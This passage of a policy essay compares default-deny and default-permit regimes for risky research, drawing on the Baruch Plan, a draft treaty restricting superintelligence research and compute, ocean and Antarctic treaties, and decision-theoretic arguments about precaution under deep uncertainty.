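The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). His version kept the monopoly on dangerous work and the licences for everything else. The Authority would have the "sole and exclusive right" to do research on atomic explosives, and it would keep re-examining the line between dangerous and other work. Baruch thought the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

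Baruch put more weight on punishment. Under his plan, running a dangerous project without a licence would be an offence, as would possessing a bomb, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect an offender. The Soviet Union would not accept this. On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to adopt a report that included the veto ban, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet delegates also complained that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The American Department of Energy's *International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate went on into 1948.

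The Authority therefore never processed an application. Nobody knows how long it would have taken to review a reactor design, how many applications it would have refused, or whether its scientists would have noticed a new danger before anyone else.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The closest modern counterpart is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could easily kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft and a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does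 not exist.

Article VIII deals with research, and it is a default-permit rule. It restricts only work that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The draft lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the computation it needs
- methods for spreading training across many sites, or for slipping under the treaty's limits
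- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Other research stays free. Scher and colleagues specifically encourage work on narrow applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis.

A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort the listed work into "controlled" and "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled work, but their government would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Prohibited work would have to stop, and governments could not let anyone fund, teach, publish or host it, even if the people doing it were in another country.

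The division could also revise these categories as the science changed, or when a researcher asked for a ruling. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could make such a change immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Article IV covers training runs and sets quite different defaults. It measures a run by the number of arithmetic operations, as Belfield's licensing scheme does.

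| Size of training run (operations) | Rule in the draft treaty |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | Free, with no report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited, with similar exceptions |

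The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which Belfield wanted companies to start notifying the government. It would rule out a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident.

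In the middle band, the developer would have to hand over the training code and give officials supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for their decision, so a developer who heard nothing would have to keep waiting.

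Suppose a university group invents a new way to train a model to read medieval handwriting. Article VIII probably leaves the group free to publish the idea and try it on a small model, because the application is narrow. A training run of 10^23 operations would need permission, which the inspectors can't give because the new technique isn't on the approved list. The technical body would first have to add the technique to the list or grant an exception. The treaty would thus permit the idea by default but forbid the large experiment by default, even though any danger comes from the same method.

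Disagreement between the two powers would also have opposite effects on training runs and research. If China approved a training run and the United States did not, the run would stop. If the technical body made an emergency addition to the list of restricted research and only one power supported it, the addition would expire and the research would be allowed again.

### Why treat ideas and experiments differently?

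Part of the reason is that large training runs are much easier to see. They need thousands of specialised chips made in a handful of factories, so the chips play roughly the role that uranium played in 1946. The draft would require anyone with more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored building.

But a limit on computation alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could do with 10^22 operations what takes 10^24 today, and so could reach without supervision a level of capability that now takes a banned amount of computation. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was alone worth about two years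 of ordinary progress. They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they don't see how the treaty could last without them.

A control on chips is more vulnerable to new ideas than a control on uranium was, because a better training method reduces the need for chips, while hydrogen bombs still needed uranium.

Scher and colleagues wanted the research restrictions to be as narrow as possible. A broader rule would also be very hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half of what an owner could keep outside the monitored buildings, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. If every new idea in AI needed prior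 approval, people could often evade the rule.

He lists 28 other ways to check compliance, including paying whistleblowers, interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations, and having AI systems read their code. Two of the 28, reviewing plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication, would bring the rules for controlled research closer to prior approval. He expects that making the research illegal would alone cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. A treaty that deterred 95 per cent of researchers would also do less good if the remaining 5 per cent were the reckless ones.

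The list in Article VIII describes restricted training methods partly by their results, which neither the researcher nor the Research Controls division may be able to predict. The same problem arises at Belfield's training gate, but would not arise with a list of chemicals.

Under Article IX of the draft, each country would set up a secure channel for reporting and containing discoveries that turn out to be restricted. This is sensible because it allows for the list sometimes failing. The channel could help contain a discovery that exists only in a few people's notes and computers, but not a polymer that had already reached the sea.

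### A ban on one goal

Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to carry out the demand in a much shorter statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably.

This rule is default-deny only for superintelligence, and other researchers could carry on as before. The burden of proof is unusually heavy because developers would have to wait for the public to agree as well as scientists. A system that every expert considered safe could still be refused if most people didn't want it, which may well be right for a technology that would affect everybody.

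The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met, how many dissenting scientists it would take to prevent a consensus, or whether public support in America would count in Indonesia. An enforcer would have to settle these questions, though a campaign statement need not. The draft treaty is a little more specific about when restrictions might end. Its suggested conditions are a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success in solving problems, an established consensus on its methods, and good controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

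A ban on a goal is also easy to evade, because a company can say that it is only building a better programming assistant. Under the treaty, the coalition would therefore presume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. As in the 1946 plan, officials would not have to prove intent.

### From banned waste to approved waste

Governments have switched from default-permit to default-deny in at least one global treaty, though it concerned waste rather than research. Under the London Convention of 1972, they agreed not to permit the dumping of certain listed wastes at sea. The London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace the convention, prohibits all dumping except for wastes on an approved list, such as dredged mud, and even those need a permit from a national authority.

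The switch carried fairly little risk. A company with an unlisted waste usually knows what it wants to get rid of and can pay to treat it or bury it on land, so a mistaken refusal costs some money but doesn't prevent an unknown discovery.

Even so, the approved list soon got in the way of storing carbon dioxide under the seabed, a useful technique for limiting climate change. The parties to the protocol added the gas to the list in 2006. They could do this quickly because the list is in an annex, and a change to an annex takes effect after 100 days for any party that doesn't object. They then found that a separate article prevented countries from exporting the gas for storage elsewhere. They agreed to change the article in 2009, but University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains that this needs formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Too few accepted, so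 in 2019 the parties decided to let countries apply the change provisionally.

An enforcer that keeps a list of approved activities should make the list easy to amend, but not so easy that an applicant with enough influence could get almost anything added.

### Research that is not dumping

The protocol has also had to deal with novel experiments such as ocean fertilisation, in which a ship spreads iron or another nutrient to make plankton bloom, in the hope that the plankton will absorb carbon dioxide and sink. The rules on dumping fitted these experiments badly because the crew adds the nutrient for a purpose, not as waste.

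In 2008, the parties resolved that they should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a framework for assessing proposals. These resolutions are not legally binding. In 2013, the parties adopted an amendment that would be legally binding and would also cover other kinds of marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate and potentially harmful interventions in the sea's natural processes.

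Article 6bis, the operative text of this amendment, requires governments to forbid the geoengineering activities listed in a new annex, unless the listing allows for a permit. Activities that aren't on the list are outside the prohibition. This is narrower than the default-deny rule that people often describe. For example, *Marine geoengineering*, by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that looks after the treaty, calls the annex a "positive list" and says that the amendment prohibits all marine geoengineering activities not on it.

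The amendment lists only ocean fertilisation, which a government may permit if it judges the project to be legitimate research. It is therefore default-deny for fertilisation and default-permit for techniques that the parties haven't yet listed. Consistent with this reading, the parties were still looking in 2025 for ways to list new techniques and draft rules for them, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. They were also preparing assessment frameworks for three more techniques: making seawater more alkaline, sinking seaweed or crop waste, and making the sea's surface more reflective.

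This is a slow way to deal with new techniques. A UN expert group reviewed 27 proposed techniques in 2019, and six years later the annex still had one entry. Meanwhile, the parties noted a growing number of activities under way, some run by private companies.

The amendment is not in force either. Britain was the first country to accept it, in 2016 (Maritime Professional, *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*), and by 2025 nine countries had done so. Two-thirds of the protocol's more than fifty parties would have to accept it, which means at least 34. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) records that the organisers reminded countries of this.

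If the amendment takes effect, national governments will decide on permits. They will have to judge the applicant's motives as well as the risk, because an experiment is not supposed to bring direct financial gain. In 2025, the parties were still discussing what counts as direct financial gain, so a company that hoped to sell carbon credits later might or might not qualify.

No worldwide count of refusals exists, but at least one delay is well known. In January 2009, the German research ministry put LOHAFEX, an iron experiment run jointly with Indian scientists, on hold while the German ship was already on its way to the Southern Ocean. The ministry commissioned outside reviews and let the experiment go ahead about two weeks later. The decision was probably quick because an expensive ship full of scientists was waiting for it. The polymer group could expect less urgency. It might not have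 to ask at all, because putting a sealant on a pipe is neither dumping nor geoengineering.

### Antarctica's duty to assess

Antarctica has the most thorough international system for reviewing research before it begins. Under the environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991, a government must assess the likely environmental effects of any research expedition it is responsible for. How detailed the assessment must be depends on whether the effects would be less than, equal to or more than "minor or transitory".

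If the government expects less than a minor or transitory impact, the scientists can start immediately. If it expects an impact at that level, it writes an initial evaluation. For anything greater, it must write a comprehensive evaluation and send a draft to all the other parties, who have 90 days to comment. The treaty's environmental committee gets the draft at least 120 days before the next annual meeting, where the governments discuss it. Under the protocol, this process can delay a decision by at most 15 months. The government must then publish a final version, with replies to the comments, at least 60 days before work begins.

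The government that wants to do the research decides whether to go ahead, and the other parties can't refuse permission. The government only has to take the evaluation into account. This system is much weaker than default-deny, but it forces people to think and to publish their reasoning, which may improve projects or discourage bad ones.

Critics of Russia's plan to drill into Lake Vostok won a public argument and some revisions, but they had no power to stop the drilling. Russian scientists wanted to look for life in the lake, which lies beneath nearly four kilometres of ice. Their borehole contained kerosene, and other scientists worried that it would contaminate water that had been isolated for a very long time. Russia circulated a draft evaluation in the early 2000s, and reviewers from other countries found it inadequate. The Russians did more work on the method, lost time to a stuck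 drill, and reached the lake in February 2012.

The initial sorting is the weak point for an unprecedented project, because someone has to predict whether its effects will be more than minor before anyone has examined it closely. That is reasonable for a new runway, but if nobody knows what an experiment will do, an optimistic scientist and government can put it in the lowest category and start the same day.

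### When silence counts as consent

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, requires prior approval for research in a large part of the world's oceans. Scientists from one country who want to work within 200 nautical miles of another country's coast need that country's consent. They must send a description of the project at least six months ahead.

A coastal state should normally consent to peaceful research meant to increase human knowledge, and it must not delay or refuse unreasonably. However, it may refuse at its discretion projects that bear directly on natural resources such as oil or fish, or that involve explosives, harmful substances or drilling into the continental shelf. These grounds concern property and local damage more than catastrophe.

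Under Article 252, scientists may start six months after sending the description to the coastal state, unless the state refuses, asks for more information or raises certain other objections within four months of receiving it. A rule that looks like default-deny therefore works as a notification scheme when the state doesn't reply. The exception is the territorial sea, the first twelve miles or so from the coast, where scientists need express consent.

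Article 252 protects researchers from delays at an understaffed ministry and gives the ministry a reason to read the requests it receives. But a captain might not want to rely on it, because the navy could well stop a foreign ship that arrives full of instruments without a letter of permission.

Implied consent has a drawback for catastrophic risks, because the projects a reviewer is least likely to understand within four months are the unusual ones that a default-deny rule is supposed to catch. The convention does let officials stop the clock by asking for more information, so a reviewer who is only puzzled doesn't have to refuse. An enforcer could copy that provision fairly safely if it limited how often officials could ask.

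The convention did not set up a central register of requests, so counting refusals and delays would require collecting figures from each country. Refused scientists also have little recourse, because a coastal state doesn't have to accept a binding court decision on how it used its discretion. Scientists can often find similar water off another coast, though, and if the work there goes well, the first country may learn that its refusal was a mistake. Under a single global enforcer, they could not go elsewhere after a refusal.

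A group with a new polymer could also go further out, to the high seas, where no coastal state has a say. For a long time, it would have needed nobody's consent there except perhaps its own government's. A new agreement on biodiversity in international waters, in force since January 2026, requires a government to screen an activity there if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". The polymer would probably meet the second condition, whereas none of the other treaties would cover it simply because it was new. But the group's own government still decides whether the activity can proceed.

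## Does deep uncertainty favour prior approval?

Under the agreement on international waters, a poorly understood effect is a reason to look more closely at a project. But uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether it's better to withhold permission by default until the effect is understood, because an authority that doesn't know what a project would do also doesn't know what the world would lose by refusing it. Listing the benefits and drawbacks of prior approval helps show which unknowns matter.

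### The cost of one project under each rule

Suppose a project has probability q of being catastrophic, in which case the loss is L. If a list of prohibitions catches a share k of catastrophic projects, default-permit leaves an expected loss of q(1 − k)L. If reviewers catch a share s, default-deny leaves q(1 − s)L. Requiring approval therefore reduces the expected loss by q(s − k)L.

Approval also produces more false refusals than a list does. Call the extra share of harmless projects lost f, and their average benefit B. Each review costs c, including the applicant's time and the delay. Some of the lost work would have been protective research, whose results lower the chance of catastrophe from other sources, as a new way of making vaccines lowers the danger from pandemics. If the average project lowers that chance by r, losing a share f of projects costs frL. Approval is the better rule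 when

q(s − k)L > fB + c + frL

Nobody knows these quantities, but invented numbers can illustrate how they interact. Let L be $10^15, or $1,000 trillion, about eight or nine years of world economic output. Suppose reviewers catch 30 percentage points more of the dangers than a list does (s − k = 0.3), approval loses a tenth of harmless projects (f = 0.1), the average harmless project is worth $2 million, and a review costs $100,000.

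If r is zero, approval costs $0.3 million per project, made up of $0.2 million in lost benefits and $0.1 million for the review. It gains 0.3 × $10^15 × q. The cost and the gain are equal when q is one in a billion.

Even a risk that small would mean about one catastrophic project every thousand years if a million projects a year needed approval. The approval regime would cost $300 billion a year, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of world output. That is a lot of money, but not an absurd premium for insurance against losing most of a decade's production.

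If r is 10^-8, losing a tenth of the projects costs another $1 million per project in forgone protection. This raises the total cost of approval to $1.3 million per project and the break-even q to about 4.3 in a billion. More than three-quarters of that total comes from catastrophes that the lost research would have prevented.

### Why high stakes don't settle the matter

A common argument for prior approval is that the stakes are so high that almost any cost is worth paying. That works if r is zero. Otherwise L appears on both sides of the inequality, and dividing by it gives

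q(s − k) > (fB + c)/L + fr

As L grows, the term with the ordinary costs approaches zero, and the test becomes whether q(s − k) is greater than fr, which doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even q if r = 0 | Break-even q if r = 10^-8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^13 | 100 in a billion | 103 in a billion |
| $10^15 | 1 in a billion | 4.3 in a billion |
| $10^17 | 0.01 in a billion | 3.3 in a billion |
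| $10^19 | 0.0001 in a billion | 3.3 in a billion |

A bigger L makes missing a danger worse, but it also makes losing research that would have prevented another catastrophe worse. In Bostrom's account, a civilisation's vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause devastation, and closes if a later technology makes it affordable to stop the damage. An authority that slows all research delays both kinds of discovery.

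The value of 10^-8 for r is probably generous. With a million projects a year, it implies that each year's research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If r were 10^-10, the break-even q would be barely above one in a billion, and the argument from high stakes would work again for losses of this size. The value of r is also an average, and fields differ widely. Vaccine research may be far more protective than average, while some fields mostly make later weapons easier to build. In those fields r is negative, and each lost project slightly improves safety. But a negative r would be a reason to do less research of that kind, with or without reviewers.

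The result depends just as heavily on s − k. If reviewers caught only 3 percentage points more than a list, the break-even q would be ten times higher, at 43 in a billion. If they caught no more than the list, approval would gain nothing, and it would be the worse rule at any q and any L as long as research is protective on balance. Reviewers can use the list, so they should do at least as well, but judging whether they do much better with unprecedented work requires looking at their record. Estimating f and c likewise requires looking at how approval has affected science in practice.

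### Acting without a probability

With good figures for everything else, the enforcer would still need q. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that a regulator sometimes needs only a range. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are known only to lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it.

This break-even method works only when the whole range of estimates for q is on one side of the threshold. For the self-copying polymer, one chemist might put q at one in a trillion and another at one in a thousand. The threshold of a few in a billion lies between them, so the method gives no answer.

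An old suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, and the polymer example shows why. If we divide the possibilities into spreading and not spreading, the chance that the polymer spreads is a half. If we divide them into spreading only in warm seas, only in cold seas, in both or in neither, the chance is three-quarters, even though the chemists have learned nothing new. Either number would also justify banning the polymer, along with nearly everything else that nobody has tried.

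Economists such as Milton Friedman denied that deep uncertainty is a problem, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they implicitly believe in. On this view, an enforcer that permits the polymer is acting as if q were below the break-even level. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strange noises, but that this doesn't mean the dogs have good evidence. He concedes that complete ignorance of the odds is rare in ordinary regulation, where officials deal with air pollution and food safety again and again. Such ignorance is much more plausible in novel research.

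### The worst case and the greatest regret

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks sensible. The choice about the polymer seems to have the same structure, since the worst result of permitting it is an ocean full of self-copying plastic and the worst result of refusing it is a leaky pipe.

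John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it was suitable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum he can guarantee himself, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

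A pipe sealant may well meet Rawls's condition about gains, because people can live without it, but research in general doesn't. Sunstein argues similarly that regulators don't need maximin to justify a precaution that costs almost nothing, and that a precaution that costs a lot fails the condition. He also imagines a society facing many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and an equal number that are very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Under maximin, the society might spend everything on the first catastrophic hazard and have nothing left for the very likely harms.

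Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes account of what the decision-maker gives up. Regret here means the difference between the result of a decision and the best result available, given how things turned out. The decision-maker picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

| How things turn out | Regret after permitting | Regret after refusing |
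| --- | --- | --- |
| The polymer seals pipes and does nothing else | None | $2 million |
| The polymer spreads through the sea | $1,000 trillion | None |
| An asteroid that nobody can stop hits the Earth | None | None |
| The work would have led to a filter that stops a pandemic | None | $1,000 trillion |

If only the pipes and the sea matter, the regret rule and maximin both favour refusal. If the asteroid is the worst thing that could happen, it is the worst case whether or not the authority permits the polymer, so maximin no longer favours either decision. The regret rule still favours refusal, because neither decision would have helped against the asteroid.

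But neither rule settles the case of the pandemic filter. Permission and refusal can each lead to a loss of $1,000 trillion, so they tie on both the worst case and regret. The enforcer could break the tie by judging one catastrophe to be slightly larger than the other, but the scenarios are so vague that it would more or less be choosing the answer.

### Does precaution forbid itself?

The philosopher Neil Manson raised this difficulty in 2002 as a general objection to the precautionary principle. He considered a strong version, the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify stopping it. But stopping it might also cause a catastrophe. Manson's objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The reply is that another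 god might reward unbelief, so the same reasoning recommends both belief and unbelief.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reached the same conclusion about strong versions of the principle. Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so he argued that the principle "leads in no direction at all". Defenders have found this hard to answer. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, writes that earlier work had not adequately addressed some fundamental challenges.

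Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is a partial answer. A chemist can explain that the polymer might spread because it copies itself and the sea contains its raw materials. Refusing it could cause a pandemic only by preventing a chain of lucky discoveries that nobody can describe in advance. An authority that counts only dangers with a credible mechanism can therefore refuse the polymer without contradicting itself.

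That answer is much weaker as a defence of a general rule. It is far-fetched that this particular polymer would have stopped a pandemic, but quite credible that a tenth of all novel research contains something that would. Past research has produced vaccines and antibiotics, and hardly anyone could have picked out the crucial projects beforehand. The self-defeat objection is therefore weak against a single refusal but strong against default-deny for all of science.

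Requiring a credible mechanism also limits precaution to dangers that somebody can already describe, and an authority could put many of those on a list. People usually want default-deny as protection against unforeseen dangers, but nobody can assess the mechanism of a danger that nobody has foreseen.

Sunstein's own, more modest alternative, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability.

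Sunstein's point about politicians supports setting up an enforcer, but it may not support default-deny once the enforcer exists. Under default-deny, an official who puts off a decision blocks the project, so the procrastination that Sunstein blames for too little precaution would instead cause too much.

The principle avoids Manson's contradiction because it requires extra care instead of forbidding every possible catastrophe. But Sunstein still needs a way to decide how much care is enough. In the 2024 essay, he says regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating the worst case. They can often give rough answers without probabilities. He supposes, for example, that a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, which seems silly if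 society can easily bear the $10 million loss.

For the polymer, the same questions favour precautions that cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, such as sealed tanks and small batches. They don't clearly favour refusing it outright, and they support refusing everything new even less. Sunstein also wants regulators to consider best cases, since a new technology may bring what he calls "miracles". He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions.

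Some philosophers would reject even this sort of balancing and give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. Their rule would leave B and c out of the inequality, so no amount of ordinary benefit could justify any extra risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which show how hard it is to combine them with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. People accept such trade-offs all the time. For instance, they fly on holiday during a flu season, when each flight might carry a new strain, and an enforcer following the absolute-priority rule would have to stop them from flying.

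### What if the answer arrives later?

Perhaps the best reason to favour default-deny when nobody knows the odds is that a refusal can be temporary, while a polymer released into the sea may be permanent. Applegate, in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, describes one of the principle's basic policies as restricting activities with uncertain but potentially serious harms until the uncertainty is largely resolved. That is close to default-deny, with the expectation that the restriction will end.

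In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic argument for waiting. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. If planners expect to learn more about the land's value, keeping it wild has an extra benefit, because they can still develop it later but can't undo the development. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count this benefit.

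Suppose a sealant is worth $2 million but has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it does $100 million of damage instead. Starting now has an expected value of about $0.98 million, so a planner who had to decide at once would go ahead. But if a year's delay costs $0.1 million and reveals whether the sealant is harmful, waiting is worth about $1.88 million, so the planner should wait.

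Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns this reasoning into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share.

The prospect of better information does not always favour caution, though. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich modelled a society that consumes something possibly harmful while scientists study it. Such a society might reasonably consume more today because it expects to learn of any harm in time to cut back. In their model, the prospect of learning justifies consuming less now only if people's "prudence", their tendency to set more aside when the future is uncertain, is more than twice as strong as their aversion to risk.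 Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution, because cutting back later would not repair the damage.

All these arguments for waiting depend on information arriving while the project is on hold, because the option to proceed later is worth little if the authority knows no more by then. In the sealant example, a delay that produced no information would waste $0.1 million. If a global enforcer refuses the polymer everywhere, nobody will make it or measure how it behaves. Theory and computer simulation might improve enough to settle the question, but the refusal removes the most direct source of evidence.

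The effects of a delay can also be irreversible. If a delay means that a method for making vaccines arrives a year after a pandemic, people it could have saved will already have died.

### The case for very slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which society does learn something by waiting. Industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

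As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A planner should therefore introduce the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up once the danger seems remote. Private firms will move too quickly, because they don't bear all the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, includes a numerical example. The chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent, and any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it. By their formula, the 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40. When the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost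 60 if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage if it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes being stuck with it more harmful. And when most of the benefits lie in a much richer future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

These results support caution about adoption, but they do not apply directly to research. In the model, using the new technology affects neither how fast it improves nor how fast people learn about its danger, so a planner who delays adoption loses only some output in the meantime. An enforcer that refuses permission for research would also stop much of the improvement and learning.

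Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without adopting it widely. They also acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn about it, and suggest studying experiments in a few industries.

### Safety from trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that most safety comes from experience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that people know how something will turn out before they try it. Under that demand, people could hardly try anything, and they would be left with existing dangers, which they reduce by trying new methods and keeping those that work.

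Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had argued earlier, in *Risk and Culture* (1982), that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may have less experience dealing with it. This is a good reason to expect r to be positive. It also suggests that a society under default-deny might become worse at handling surprises, including natural ones that no enforcer can forbid.

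The obvious reply is that trial and error works only if someone survives the error and can correct it. When boilers exploded, for example, engineers designed better ones. If a first mistake with the polymer destroyed marine life everywhere, later chemists might know exactly what had gone wrong, but that knowledge would be of little use.

This reply leaves Wildavsky's argument intact for most research. An exploding boiler harms the people near it, and a small boiler does less harm than a large one, so engineers can start small. A spoonful of a self-copying material might do as much damage as a tanker full of it. That difference is one reason to consider limiting precaution to harms that spread without bound.

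In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) uses a two-period model to compare "lab learning", in which evidence of harm arrives whether or not people adopt AI, with learning by doing, in which wider adoption makes people more likely to discover a hidden harm.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4, with next period's results counting for 90 per cent of this period's. With no way to learn, a planner should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. With learning by doing and the ability to stop, the limit rises to about 39 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but gains 0.63 from being able to continue only if the technology proves safe. (Gans's January 2024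 draft prints this limit with a sign error, but the correct figure follows from his payoff equation.)

If the planner can't stop, the effect of learning depends on whether adoption looked worthwhile to begin with. With the same payoffs and a 24 per cent chance of harm, learning lowers the best level of adoption from 100 per cent to about 53 per cent. With a 26 per cent chance of harm, it raises the best level from zero to about 47 per cent.

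*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, says the argument for precaution is "turned on its head" when harms can be assessed only in real use. That is fair for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as misinformation, lost jobs and disruption in schools. Society survives these harms, and they depend on how millions of people behave, which a laboratory can't reproduce very well.

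The same model offers much less support for permitting projects that could be catastrophic. If the benefit is $2 million and the loss is $10^15, a planner who cannot learn should accept a chance of harm of up to 2 in a billion. Learning by doing, with the ability to stop, raises that limit only to 3.8 in a billion, because the planner still suffers the catastrophe that reveals the harm. More periods would raise the limit further, since a safe technology would go on producing benefits, but the model assumes that another period always follows the harm, which would not be true if society went extinct.

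Gans thinks learning in the lab works best when the process there is the same as the process outside, as it often is with drugs and other physical products. The polymer is such a product, so tests in tanks of seawater could reveal a good deal without releasing any into the ocean. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), he recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. For chemistry, an enforcer could allow tests in sealed tanks fairly freely and require approval for anything larger. This would work only if the tanks don't leak and somebody has recognised that the polymer needs to be contained.

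He also wants governments to support a variety of AI designs. If the dominant design proves harmful, society will need another to switch to, and by then it may be too late to start developing one. Default-deny for novel work would discourage this variety, because familiar designs would proceed while unfamiliar ones waited for a reviewer.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators adjust the rules for most new technologies as evidence arrives, and deal separately with extreme dangers. For those, regulators should first specify the extreme outcomes, then use scenario planning to help people imagine them before they happen. The division makes sense, although it requires people to imagine unprecedented dangers, which the writers of a list also found difficult.

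### Why not make researchers pay afterwards?

Governments often allow an activity and let the courts punish those who cause harm. A group that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to be careful, and no official needs to read its plans. Default-permit would be much safer if this approach worked for catastrophes.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with prior regulation in 1984. Liability has an advantage when people understand the risks of their own activities better than a regulator would. It also costs less to run, because courts act only when harm occurs. Prior regulation has the advantage when those responsible couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

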